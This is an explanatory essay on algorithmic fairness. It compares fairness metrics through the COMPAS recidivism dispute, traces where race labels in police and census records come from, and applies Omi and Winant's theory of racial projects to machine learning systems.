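# Racial projects and relational conceptions of race in algorithmic fairness research

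## Fairness metrics and the race column in the data

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research, mostly within computer science, on whether automated systems treat social groups justly and how to build systems that do. Researchers typically study programs that help people decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release from jail. To compare how a program treats different groups, they have to know who belongs to which group. They usually take this from a column in the data that assigns each person a race, and they start their analysis from there.

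Since about 2018, a small line of work has objected to representing race as a column that assigns one label to each person. Its proponents draw on the sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant, whose theory of racial projects concerns how people define races and distribute resources along racial lines. On their account, race is a relation between groups that institutions and habits maintain, and a single label per person leaves much of it out. Judging this objection requires knowing something about what the column does in the mathematics and where its labels come from.

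### Predictors and protected attributes

Most fairness research concerns supervised learning, in which a program learns from past cases with known outcomes. Benthall and Haynes's *Racial categories in machine learning* (2019) sets out the usual notation. X stands for the features, the data about each person, such as age or number of previous arrests. Y is the outcome the program learns to predict. The program uses past pairs of X and Y to derive a rule, called the predictor, which gives a prediction, Ŷ, for people whose outcome is not yet known. A is the protected attribute, which records membership of a group such as a race or a sex. Researchers generally assume that all these data are accurate, and then define fairness as a formal property of the predictor.

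The field's best-known case puts some content into the letters. COMPAS is a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, using interviews, questionnaires and official records. Its developer was the company Northpointe, since renamed Equivant. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and checked them against later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of "higher risk", because Northpointe's own guide told users that medium and high scores draw more attention from supervising agencies. Here, then, X is what the tool knows about a defendant, Y is a new arrest within two years, Ŷ is the higher-risk rating, and A is race. For the two largest groups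 the counts were these:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

### Five definitions of fairness

The simplest definition is fairness through unawareness, which requires only that the program not explicitly use A. COMPAS met this requirement. Benthall and Haynes point out that race was not among the tool's inputs, but that its scores still correlated with race because other inputs did. This is the standard reason for considering unawareness too weak, and it led researchers to group fairness metrics, which are statistics that they compute separately for each value of A and then compare.

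Demographic parity requires the program to give the prediction at the same rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The left side is the share of group 0 that receives the prediction 1, and the right side is the same share for group 1. In the Broward data, 59% of Black defendants had a higher-risk score, against 35% of white defendants, so COMPAS failed this test. The formula does not include Y, so a tool could pass while flagging the wrong people, as long as it flagged the same share of each group. A perfect predictor would fail if police rearrested the two groups at different rates.

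Equal opportunity brings the outcome in. It compares only the people for whom Y turned out to be 1:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

The name "equal opportunity" makes most sense in lending, where Y = 1 might mean that a borrower repays and the formula requires that good borrowers in each group have the same chance of a loan. In COMPAS, a positive prediction counts against the defendant. The formula then compares how often the tool flagged people who were later arrested again, which was 72% of the time for Black defendants and 52% for white defendants.

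Equalized odds adds the same demand for people whose outcome was 0:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

The groups must have equal false positive rates (the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool flagged) and equal false negative rates (the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool did not flag).

Calibration turns the condition around. As Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, put it, the actual outcome must be independent of the protected attribute once one knows the estimated outcome. If S is the score, then for every value s:

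P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1)

A score of 7 should mean the same chance of a new arrest whoever has it. Predictive parity, the version for yes-or-no predictions, applies this requirement only to the people the tool flagged.

### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica charged that the tool's errors disadvantaged Black defendants and favoured white ones. This was a complaint about equalized odds, though the reporters did not use the term. Among defendants who were not arrested again, the tool rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, it rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk.

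Northpointe answered with the other kind of test. In ProPublica's own table, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with higher-risk scores were later arrested again, so by that standard the rating meant much the same thing for both groups. In Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company also said that several statistical mistakes by the reporters had led to "a false conclusion of racial bias".

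A tool cannot satisfy both sides when the groups have different base rates, meaning that Y = 1 is more common in one group than in the other (here 51% and 39%). For example, a tool with equal error rates might flag 70% of the people who will reoffend and 30% of those who will not, in both groups. If half of a group reoffends, 70% of its flagged members will reoffend. If only 40% of a group reoffends, the figure is 61%, so a flag indicates a different risk of reoffending in each group.

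ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* argued that the base rates had not misled the reporters. In a regression that held age, gender, criminal history and later arrests constant, Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. ProPublica also cited likelihood ratios, 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, as a measure that does not depend on the base rate. This second argument is weaker than it looks because the ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, so citing it repeats the original complaint in another form. ProPublica also interpreted the ratios to mean that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but its own table shows reoffending rates of 59% for higher-scoring white defendants and 63% for higher-scoring Black defendants.

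A decade later, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives what is now the usual verdict, that both parties were right but were measuring different things. Calibration addresses the judge's question of how likely a person with a given score is to reoffend, whereas a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being wrongly flagged. Mathematics cannot determine whose question should count for more.

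### Where the labels came from

Both sides computed their figures from the same race column, and neither questioned it.

ProPublica used classifications from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which identified defendants as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or, in 343 cases, "Other". Hanna and colleagues noticed that the published method does not explain how defendants were classified, and in August 2019 they asked Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica reporters, who said he did not know how the county did it. They also could not establish why the county used those categories. The list resembles that of the US census, except that it treats Hispanic as a race, while the census treats it as an ethnicity that people of any race can have. Hanna and colleagues guess that the list goes back to a 1977 federal directive, which put Hispanics in a single list of five groups alongside Black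 and white people.

Operationalization is the step from the idea of race to something a clerk can record. A form with five boxes is one operationalization of race, and an open question that people answer in their own words is another. After the sheriff's office recorded race, each later user of the records made further choices about it. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (2010), a Florida State University study that tested the tool on 2009 bookings for the same office, reported four groups: white, Black, Hispanic and other. ProPublica gave separate error rates only for Black and white defendants, which left 1,064 of the 7,214 people in that part of its analysis outside the comparison. The COMPAS data became a common test bed for new methods in computer science, although *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) relays advice against using them that way, and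 researchers kept recoding race. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) folds Native American and Asian defendants into "Other" to make the groups larger. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) reduces race to two values so that a new method can be compared with older ones that accept only two. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), which uses a larger set of 60,789 COMPAS records, has a single variable for whether a person is Black. The people who made these choices did so for convenience and are mostly open about it.

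Every race column depends on an earlier act of labelling. According to Hanna and colleagues, police forces label people in different ways: some ask the person, some copy state records, and some rely on what an officer sees. A label based on what an officer sees is an ascription, a race that another person or an institution assigns to someone. For *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024) interviewed seven people who knew the record systems of various agencies. They learned that the arresting officer typically enters the label in the police incident report soon after the arrest, and that it then passes to the jail, the prosecutor and the court. Hardly anyone corrects it, because a correction requires formal paperwork and might help the defence suggest that the police had the wrong suspect.

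One person can therefore have different races in different records, and the sociologist Pamela Oliver told Hanna and colleagues that this happens even within a single jurisdiction. In *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, Gera and Pierson (2024) studied drivers whom state patrols in Arizona, Colorado and Texas had stopped more than once. They found that 9% were recorded as different races at different stops, usually white at one and Hispanic at another. Florida state troopers choose one of six codes for the race they perceive. WLRN's *'Data masking'?* (2026) reviewed 107 cases from one trooper who patrolled a mostly Hispanic city and had marked none of the drivers as Hispanic. In at least seven cases, court clerks later changed the entry from white to Hispanic.

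How much this matters for the COMPAS figures depends on which labels are wrong. Finlay and colleagues linked court and prison records to census and Social Security data, where the person or a family member usually reports race. The two sets of records disagreed on race for 17% of defendants, but the rate varied widely by group. Courts had recorded more than 94% of white people as white and more than 96% of Black people as Black, but only about 15% of Hispanic people as Hispanic. They recorded most other Hispanic people as white. *Crisis Control through Administrative Records*, a conference paper from August 2026, matches 735,166 Florida traffic stops to voter registrations and finds much the same pattern, with one exception. After the killing of Trayvon Martin in February 2012, officers began recording more Black drivers as white, and this continued until 2014.

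So the "white" group in Broward County probably included a fair number of people who would have called themselves Hispanic, but errors in the white label alone do not explain the gap ProPublica found. In the national data, at least 80% of the people whom agencies recorded as white were also white by the census measure. As a rough limit, suppose that a fifth of Broward's white defendants were mislabelled and, unrealistically, that every one of them had a low score and no new arrest. Removing them all would raise the white false positive rate from 23% to 35%, still well below the 45% for Black defendants.

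If the question is whether police treat people differently by race, the race the officer perceived may be exactly the right thing to record, which is why California Attorney General (2020) uses officers' perceptions. Gera and Pierson compared stops of the same driver in which officers had recorded different races, a comparison that would have been impossible if the data had been "cleaned" by giving each driver one race. They found that searches were 0.4 percentage points more likely when the officer recorded the driver as Hispanic than when the officer recorded the same driver as white. This is a sizeable difference, since the average search rate was only 1.7%.

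Benthall and Haynes argue that a race label records an event at a particular time and place, and that good practice would be to note beside it who ascribed the race, when, and in what circumstances. Leaving this out invites reification, which means treating a category that people made as a natural fact. Researchers can do this without believing in natural races, simply by loading the column, calling it A and computing with it. Hanna and colleagues share the worry, but they do not want to abolish the column, because race still shapes people's lives whatever its origins, and without some record of it ProPublica could not have found the disparity.

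Defenders of the usual methods can accept nearly all of this. They can agree that labels are noisy and that categories have histories, document both, and continue their analysis. Better documentation would be enough if race were a fixed property that forms sometimes record badly, as it is on the attribute view. The critics deny that race is such a property, which raises the question of what, if anything, researchers lose by treating A as a fixed property.

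## Race as a social relation: Omi and Winant's theory of racial projects

The critics of the race column take their alternative mostly from *Racial Formation in the United States*, which Omi and Winant published in 1986 and revised in 1994 and 2014. When the two began writing, most American social scientists explained race in terms of something else. Some expected racial groups to assimilate as Irish and Italian immigrants had, some treated racism as a by-product of class conflict, and others compared Black Americans to a colonized nation. Omi and Winant thought these approaches missed what was particular to race, that people keep fighting over the categories and changing them.

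### Racial formation and racial projects

In the third edition of *Racial Formation in the United States*, quoted in Perlego's *What is Racial Formation Theory?* (2024), Omi and Winant define racial formation as the social and historical process through which people create, live with, change and destroy racial identities. They introduced the idea of a racial project in 1994 to explain who creates and destroys these identities.

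A racial project both interprets race and organizes or distributes resources along racial lines. Interpreting race can mean describing a group, explaining its situation or deciding who belongs to it. The definition that Hanna and colleagues quote includes political and cultural resources as well as economic ones. For example, from the 1930s the US Federal Housing Administration told its appraisers that Black residents made a neighbourhood a bad risk, and it mostly refused to insure loans there. The risk rating was a claim about what race means, and the refusals helped determine who could buy a house and build wealth. A private prejudice that never affected anyone's prospects would not be a racial project, because it would not distribute resources, and neither would a hailstorm that happened to hit mostly Black neighbourhoods, because it would involve no interpretation of race.

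Omi and Winant's definition of a racial project changed slightly between editions. The 1994 version, which Carbado and Harris quote in *New Racial Preferences*, describes an effort to "re-organize and redistribute resources". By the third edition, the definition refers to an effort to organize and distribute them, so it also includes efforts to keep the existing distribution.

Racial projects range from everyday encounters to legislation. Omi and Winant describe how people notice a stranger's race on first meeting, and how many become uneasy when they cannot tell what it is. Larger projects include the segregation statutes and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. A project need not mention race. California's voters banned racial preferences in public university admissions in 1996, and Carbado and Harris argue that ignoring race creates its own preference, favouring applicants who can tell their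 life story without mentioning race over those who cannot.

Racial projects are not necessarily racist. In the third edition, a project is racist if it creates or reproduces structures of domination on the basis of racial meanings and identities, and anti-racist if it undoes or resists such structures. Many projects do neither, such as a company's campaign to sell a shampoo to Black women. The 1994 test was narrower because it also required a racist project to rely on essentialist categories, meaning that it treated each race as having a fixed nature. The later test also covers projects in which officials maintain a racial hierarchy without believing that races have fixed natures. Both tests depend on a judgement about what domination is rather than on motive, so two people who agree on every fact about affirmative action could still classify it differently.

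Omi and Winant also describe how racial projects accumulate over time. Government agencies maintain a racial order through law and routine, and for long periods most people accept it or cannot do much about it. A movement then challenges the order, as the civil rights movement did. Officials respond by adopting the more moderate demands and confining the rest to areas where they do little to disrupt existing arrangements. This new settlement lasts until the next challenge. This part of the theory draws heavily on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who held that stable rule depends on consent as well as force.

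### Why the body stays in the theory

Omi and Winant reject two opposite views of race, which EBSCO's *Racial formation theory* summarizes as the beliefs that races are fixed entities and that race is an illusion. The list of races keeps changing, which would be impossible if races were fixed. If race were an illusion, pointing out the mistake should weaken it, but scientists have done so for decades with little effect on residential segregation.

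Omi and Winant define race as a concept that expresses social conflicts and interests by referring to different types of human bodies. In the third edition, they call race "ocular" because people read it from one another's appearance. This reference to the body distinguishes race from class and religion, which also sort people into unequal groups. It also helps explain why race is so hard to escape, because strangers can classify a person on sight, and that person has little say in how they are classified.

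But physical features do not determine racial categories. People differ visibly in countless ways, and someone had to choose skin colour and hair texture over height or ear shape. The same features are also classified differently in different countries. Desmond and Emirbayer (2009), in *What is Racial Domination?*, mention Brazil, where the census has five categories but people use many more terms in everyday life, such as *moreno claro* (light brown), that follow skin tone more than descent. In South Africa, the category Black has included Chinese South Africans since 2008 because it now covers the groups that apartheid oppressed, a decision that had almost nothing to do with appearance.

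The Burakumin of Japan are an awkward case for Omi and Winant. Many Japanese have regarded this group, whose ancestors did work that others thought unclean, as a separate race, although they look no different from other Japanese. If race has to be visible, the Burakumin are not a race but something more like a caste. Desmond and Emirbayer avoid the problem by allowing race to be based on either appearance or ancestry.

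### What "relational" adds

Desmond and Emirbayer define race as a "symbolic category" that people base on phenotype (visible bodily features) or ancestry, construct in particular social and historical contexts, and mistake for a natural category. It is symbolic in that naming a group helps to create it. For example, "Native American" became a category only after Europeans arrived in North America and needed a word for the Choctaws, Crows, Hopis and everyone else already living there. Mistaking race for a natural category matters because it leads people to look for the causes of a group's poverty within the group, and makes them less inclined to look at laws, employers and banks.

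Omi and Winant's chapter on racial formation opens with the well-known case of Susie Guillory Phipps, a blond, blue-eyed woman who had always thought of herself as white. When she applied for a passport, she learned that Louisiana had registered her as Black. A state rule made anyone with one thirty-second Black ancestry legally Black. Phipps sued in 1982 and lost. Desmond and Emirbayer write that she had a single Black ancestor, a great-great-great-great-grandmother, but that would make her one sixty-fourth Black, half the legal threshold. Press reports gave the state's own figure as three thirty-seconds. Whichever figure is right, nothing about Phipps changed when she saw the certificate, though she learned something about her legal position. Desmond and Emirbayer call race a "well-founded fiction" because it has no basis in nature, but people organize so much around it that it has real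 consequences.

Calling race relational adds the claim that a racial position exists only relative to other positions. Similarly, a woman is a creditor because somebody owes her money, and nobody could discover this by examining her alone. If the debtor pays, she stops being a creditor without changing in any other way. On the relational conception, being white is likewise a position in an arrangement that also includes people who are not white, and what it amounts to depends on what each group gets under that arrangement.

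Citizenship law shows how literally this could apply. Benthall and Haynes recount that Congress in 1790 opened naturalization to any "free white person" who had lived in the country for two years, and that the racial restrictions on Asian immigrants lasted until 1952. Courts had to decide who was white. In 1922 the Supreme Court turned down Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan and had studied at the University of California, because he was not Caucasian. Three months later Bhagat Singh Thind, a Sikh from Punjab, argued that he was Caucasian according to the anthropology of the day. The Court accepted that he might be, but turned him down because ordinary Americans would not call him white. The justices had no stable list of features that made a person white, but they knew that eligibility for citizenship depended on their answer.

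The comparison with debt is limited because a debt usually links two parties who agreed to it, while racial positions link whole groups and apply to people who never agreed to them. A defender of the attribute view can also point out that banks record who their creditors are in a column. A column can record a person's position in a relation, but not the terms of the relation or who maintains it.

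### The census from 1790 to the one-drop rule

The US census is a good test of the theory because the government has had to decide on its racial categories every ten years. If Omi and Winant are right, each revision should involve both an interpretation of race and a distribution of resources. The interpretation is always easy to find, but the distribution is sometimes less obvious.

The first census, in 1790, sorted people into five categories: free white males of 16 and over, free white males under 16, free white females, all other free persons, and slaves. Its purpose was to distribute seats in the House of Representatives. For this, the Constitution only required officials to separate free people from enslaved people, who counted as three-fifths of a person each, and to leave out "Indians not taxed". A free Black man counted as much as a white one, so the word "white" on the form didn't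 affect how many seats a state got. But Congress limited naturalization to free white people in the same month it passed the census law, and two years later it restricted the militia to white men, whose numbers the census supplied.

In 1850 officials added "mulatto" to the US census, for people of mixed Black and white ancestry. Melissa Nobles's history of census categories, *Shades of Citizenship* (2000), connects the change to the Alabama physician Josiah Nott, who believed that Black and white people belonged to separate species and that children they had together would be sickly and infertile. Supporters of this idea wanted figures to test it. In 1890 Congress went further and had census-takers record "quadroons", with one Black grandparent, and "octoroons", with one Black great-grandparent. Being recorded as a quadroon didn't directly benefit or harm anyone, but other laws that drew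 on the same way of thinking distributed rights and resources by race. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court approved "separate but equal" facilities after Louisiana removed a man with one Black great-grandparent from a white railway carriage.

According to Benthall and Haynes, the census replaced the fractions with the single category "Negro" in 1900, brought back "mulatto" in 1910 and 1920, and dropped it permanently in 1930. From then on, any known African ancestry made a person Negro, which Americans called the one-drop rule. By this time many things depended on the label, including which schools a child could attend. Hanna and colleagues report that 41 colonies and states had laws against interracial marriage when such laws were most widespread. State legislatures wrote their own definitions of race, which did not always match the Census Bureau's. Louisiana, for example,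 was still using fractions when Phipps went to court.

Omi and Winant say that people contest racial categories. In 1930, for example, the U.S. Census Bureau listed "Mexican" as a race. Mexican Americans and the Mexican government protested, and in 1940 census-takers went back to recording most Mexicans as white.

### From self-identification to Directive 15

Until the middle of the twentieth century, the race in census records was largely assigned by census-takers, who usually judged it by looking at the household. In 1960 the Census Bureau began sending forms to most homes for residents to complete, and by 1970 most residents also mailed them back. The Bureau made the change mainly to cut costs and reduce census-takers' errors, but it also meant that millions of Americans reported their own race for the first time, choosing from the Bureau's list.

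The purpose of the numbers changed soon afterwards. According to a civil rights report from Census Counts (2014), leaders had used census data on race for more than 150 years to keep the white majority in its position. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, lawyers used the same data against employers and legislatures. For example, to show that a district map weakened Black voters, plaintiffs needed to know how many Black people lived on each block.

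Federal agencies soon found that they could not compare their figures, because each had its own categories. In 1977 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House agency, issued what became Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. It named four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and recorded Hispanic origin separately. Agencies could also use a single list of five categories, which may be the source of Broward County's categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) gives comparability across datasets as one of the directive's aims. The directive's drafters added that the categories were not scientific and should not be used to determine eligibility for federal programmes.

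People still had reasons to care which category they were in. The 1930 census had listed immigrants from India as "Hindu", as if that were a race, and the 1970 census counted them as white. An organization of Indian Americans then asked for a category of their own, partly to claim protection as a minority. The 1977 directive moved them to Asian, the third racial category in which the federal government had put people like Thind since 1930.

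The 1997 revision separated Pacific Islanders from Asians and let people choose more than one race. The second change was a compromise. Some parents of mixed children had wanted a single "multiracial" box, which civil rights organizations opposed because it would shrink the counts of every minority. Enforcement agencies then needed a way to count someone who ticked both Black and white, and in 2000 OMB told them to assign that person to the minority group. OMB did this to protect people from discrimination, but the method resembles the one-drop rule.

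The census first let people choose more than one race in 2000. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, reports that the number who chose two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, or from 2.9% to 10.2% of the population. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of this increase to changes in how it worded the question and coded the answers. Anyone who used both censuses as training data would find millions of people whose recorded race had changed, many of them only because the form was different.

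### The 2024 revision and the proposal to stop asking

By then the separate questions were failing for many Latinos, who saw no race on the list that described them and chose "Some other race". CBS News quotes 2020 census figures showing that 26.2 million of the 27.9 million people who gave only that answer were Hispanic or Latino.

OMB revised the directive in March 2024, and Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census that would reshape voting maps* (2026) describes the main changes. There is now a single question, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", with Hispanic or Latino as one of the boxes. People of Middle Eastern or North African origin, whom agencies previously had to count as white, now have their own box. The Bureau's research suggested that the new form would fit people's identities better and produce more precise figures, which would help enforce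 anti-discrimination law. Some researchers worried that Afro-Latinos would disappear from the statistics if they ticked only one box.

The revision remains in force, but few people have seen it on a form. OMB (2025) confirmed in September that the new standards "continue to be in effect" but gave agencies six more months, until September 2029, to comply. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported in December that Trump administration officials were considering not using the changes at all. In March 2026, OMB (2026) postponed the deadline for agencies' plans to March 2027, and in May the Census Bureau cited this delay when it dropped the new question from the 2027 American Community Survey, its largest survey.

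In September 2026 the Bureau went much further and proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census. The proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), states that the count "should be colorblind" and calls race an "immaterial" characteristic for distributing seats. The Bureau also expects more people to answer a shorter form. Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the proposal, counted 149,928 public comments by the November 2 deadline. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) found that most opposed the rule, though 45 House Republicans wrote in support. The Bureau must send Congress its list of topics by April 1, 2027.

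Omi and Winant would call the proposal another racial project, though its defenders see it as the end of official racial classification in the census. They analyse colour-blindness as an interpretation of race, in this case that race is irrelevant to the count. The distributive effect would come through voting-rights cases, for which MALDEF (2026), a Latino legal organization, calls reliable census data critical. Federal race data would not vanish, because the American Community Survey could still collect them and the Bureau might fill the gap from government records. Contreras notes that the Bureau already combines records to determine people's race in some of its work and has not said whether it would do so in 2030. Doing so would reverse much of the shift from ascription to self-identification that began in 1960.

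### Does the theory understate white domination?

Some sociologists who agree that race is a social product still criticize Omi and Winant's theory. In *Rethinking Racial Formation Theory* (2013), Joe Feagin and Sean Elias object that Omi and Winant say too little about who has held power. Feagin and Elias argue that white elites built American institutions on stolen land and slave labour, and that white families have passed on the proceeds ever since. In their view, describing this history as many competing racial projects makes it sound like an open contest. They also think Omi and Winant overestimate how much the civil rights movement changed. The encyclopedia entry *Formation, Racial* attributes a similar criticism to the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, that the theory lacks a systemic account of race.

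Omi and Winant replied in the same journal with *Resistance Is Futile?*. They argued that if white domination were as complete as Feagin and Elias suggest, nobody could explain how Black Americans and others had ever won anything. They did not deny the domination, but they wanted a theory that also accounted for the people who fought it and for the divisions among white Americans over it.

The history of the census gives some support to each theory. For about 170 years, nearly every revision suited the people who ran the country, and the theory of racial projects does not easily explain why one side won so consistently. But a theory of continuous domination has difficulty explaining how civil rights lawyers used a tool of segregation to fight it after 1965. Feagin and Elias can correctly reply that the wealth gap between Black and white families persisted through these changes, and the theory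 of racial projects by itself does not predict how large that gap should be or how fast it should close.

### Does everything count as a racial project?

The concept may also be too broad. If noticing a stranger's skin colour, passing the Voting Rights Act and deleting a question from a form are all racial projects, it is hard to find much in American life that the concept excludes. Mailing out census forms in 1960 to save money would also seem to count, since it changed who decides a person's race.

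Omi and Winant accept that the concept is broad. They believe that race runs through American institutions and everyday life, so a concept that applied only to a few dramatic cases would misdescribe the country. They also have a separate test for racism, so calling something a racial project does not condemn it. This reply is fair, but it concedes that the label is not very informative. Keeping the race question and dropping it are both racial projects, so the label cannot help anyone choose between them. A useful analysis also has to explain how each project interprets race and how it distributes resources.

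### Is race a good term of analysis?

Mara Loveman and Loïc Wacquant doubt that sociologists should rely on the word "race" at all. Both distinguish the terms people use in ordinary life from terms that explain what those people do. Loveman's *Is "Race" Essential?* (1999), a criticism of Bonilla-Silva, argues that scholars who explain events by "race" tend to assume that a category on paper corresponds to a real group with shared interests, when they should find out whether it does. She wants them to study how people draw boundaries between groups and when those boundaries harden, without deciding in advance that racial boundaries differ in kind from ethnic ones. Wacquant, in *For an Analytic of Racial Domination* (1997), would replace the general notion of race with particular mechanisms, such as categorization, discrimination, segregation and violence, which researchers can examine one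 at a time.

Bonilla-Silva replied that a category that has shaped people's lives for centuries does produce groups with different interests, and that a vocabulary without race makes this harder to see. Desmond and Emirbayer take a middle position. They keep the word "race" but cite Loveman's point that official categories and everyday identification often differ, and their definition presents race as something people wrongly take to be natural.

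Loveman's warning is probably the more practical one for anyone who works with data. "Hispanic" in a census table covers Cuban exiles in Miami and farmworkers from Oaxaca, and the table cannot show whether they see themselves as one group or whether employers treat them as one. Researchers can ask these questions within Omi and Winant's theory, but the theory does not require them to.

### Spencer's argument that the census races are biological populations

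The philosopher Quayshawn Spencer makes a different objection. In *A Radical Solution to the Race Problem* (2014), he observes that Americans largely defer to OMB's categories when they talk about race. He argues that the five races in OMB's 1997 directive match a division that population geneticists had found independently. In 2002 Noah Rosenberg and colleagues analysed DNA from 1,056 people in 52 populations and used a computer program to sort them into five clusters by genetic similarity alone. The clusters corresponded roughly to Africa, Europe with western and southern Asia, East Asia, the Pacific islands with New Guinea, and the Americas. Spencer concludes that American race terms refer to these five populations, and so to something biologically real.

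Rosenberg's team found that differences between the major groups made up only 3 to 5% of human genetic variation, and Spencer does not suggest that the clusters explain differences in income or intelligence. His claim still contradicts Omi and Winant, who hold that racial categories have no biological basis.

The weak point in Spencer's argument is the match between OMB's categories and the five genetic clusters. The researcher chooses how many clusters the program finds, and five is one choice among several. With five, the program groups people from Pakistan with Europeans, while OMB counts them as Asian. OMB also defined American Indians partly by tribal affiliation or community attachment, which no genetic test can detect. Phipps would have fallen almost entirely into the cluster with Europeans, but Louisiana declared her Black. Spencer can respond that people often misapply a word without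 changing what it refers to, as sailors did when they called whales fish. But the 2024 revision makes his position harder to defend, because OMB now separates Middle Eastern and North African people from white people, while the five-cluster analysis groups people from the Middle East with Europeans. If Americans keep deferring to OMB, their categories will have moved away from the clusters for reasons unrelated to genetics.

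## Machine learning systems as racial projects

The anthropologist Emanuel Moss introduced the theory of racial projects to the main conference on algorithmic fairness in January 2019, through a tutorial he prepared for the meeting. In *Translation Tutorial*, Moss (2019) criticized researchers for trying to reduce racial disparities without any theory of race and for taking their categories as given. In one exercise, a census had changed its racial labels between two counts, and participants had to work out what the change implied about the data and the population.

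The computational social scientist Benthall and the sociologist Haynes gave a much fuller account at the same conference. They used Omi and Winant's theory to explain how racial inequality sustains itself, to classify software, and to propose a new kind of fairness method.

### A cycle of sorting and unequal outcomes

Benthall and Haynes describe racial inequality as a cycle. People assign one another to races using bodily features, signs of social class and beliefs about ancestry. These assignments affect where people live, which schools they attend and whom they know. The resulting groups then face different opportunities. For example, residents of a neighbourhood with few banks and many police patrols will have more unpaid debts and arrests than residents of one with many banks and few patrols. People treat the differences in income or arrests as evidence that the races really do differ,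 and this belief shapes later assignments.

A program trained on past cases can reproduce the racial inequality that shaped them, even if the people using it hold no opinion about race. Suppose a bank trains a lending program on repayment records from a segregated city. Borrowers from poorer Black neighbourhoods have defaulted more often, partly because they had less family money to fall back on, so the program refuses more applicants like them. Those applicants then can't buy houses elsewhere, the city stays segregated, and next year's records look much the same.

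Sociologists have documented the sorting and the unequal outcomes at length, but there is less evidence for the last step, in which those outcomes sustain the racial categories. Benthall and Haynes cite the sociologists Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner, who found that the race Americans reported, or that others assigned to them, sometimes changed after events such as going to prison or receiving welfare. Critics replied that Saperstein and Penner had mistaken measurement error for real change. Another study found that Hungarians of mixed descent were more likely to identify as Roma when they were in economic difficulty. Even if both findings are right, they show only that hardship can move a person from one category to another, not that it sustains the categories themselves.

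Benthall and Haynes admit that the cycle is an oversimplification. They regard segregation as the root cause, so they want to interrupt the cycle at the sorting stage by having software treat separated groups alike. But a cycle has no natural starting point, and a law against unequal treatment by banks would also interrupt it.

### Blind or race-conscious

This leaves software designers with a dilemma. They can leave race out, as Northpointe did with COMPAS, but their program will then learn and reproduce the inequality in its data. Or they can use race to correct the program's decisions, but then they have to sort people into the same categories that sustain the cycle. Benthall and Haynes think this reifies race even when the purpose is anti-racist. They add that it invites political opposition, and that collecting race data for a good purpose also makes the data available for a bad one.

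The evidence for the two dangers is not equally strong. ProPublica could count the Black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly flagged, but Benthall and Haynes have no comparable measure of how much a researcher strengthens racial categories by computing error rates for them. They rely instead on historical evidence that civil rights law adopted the categories segregationists had used and, in their view, reinforced them. Someone who wants to keep race data can accept this and still think that detecting discrimination justifies some reification.

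Since 2025 the US government has moved towards race-blindness. *Race-Conscious Data* (Lin, 2026) describes several of the steps. An executive order in April 2025 set out to eliminate, as far as possible, disparate-impact liability, the doctrine under which a neutral-looking practice can count as discrimination because of its effects. In December the Justice Department rescinded parts of its civil rights regulations to comply with the order. In May 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission submitted for review a plan to end the reports in which large employers count their workers by race and sex. Lin argues that suppressing race data would also weaken individual discrimination claims, because a worker often has to show how the employer treated colleagues of another race.

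Some of the arguments for these measures resemble Benthall and Haynes's own. Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump presidency, objected that sorting employees by race is crude and puts them into categories that do not fully fit their heritage. Benthall and Haynes could accept this objection and still reject the plan, because they think institutions that ignore race will reproduce racial inequality. So showing that racial categories are artificial isn't enough to decide whether an employer should record them.

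### Three questions about a system

Benthall and Haynes offer a checklist for finding out which of these dangers a system poses. It has three questions, each with three possible answers:

| Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the designers treat race? | They tried to be blind to it | They built the software as a racial project | They enabled users to pursue racial projects |
| Do the input data include race? | Not explicitly | Yes, by ascription | Yes, by self-identification |
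| Do the outputs include race? | No | Yes, the system assigns it | Only through users' interpretation |

Type A systems risk reproducing inequality, and type B systems risk reifying race. The effects of type C systems depend largely on what users do. One system can belong to several types. For example, a search engine that returns photographs of people may not record race in its data, but users will see races in the pictures and may draw conclusions from who appears for which search. Benthall and Haynes warn against blaming the software for every such conclusion, so they want analysts to examine inputs, software and outputs separately.

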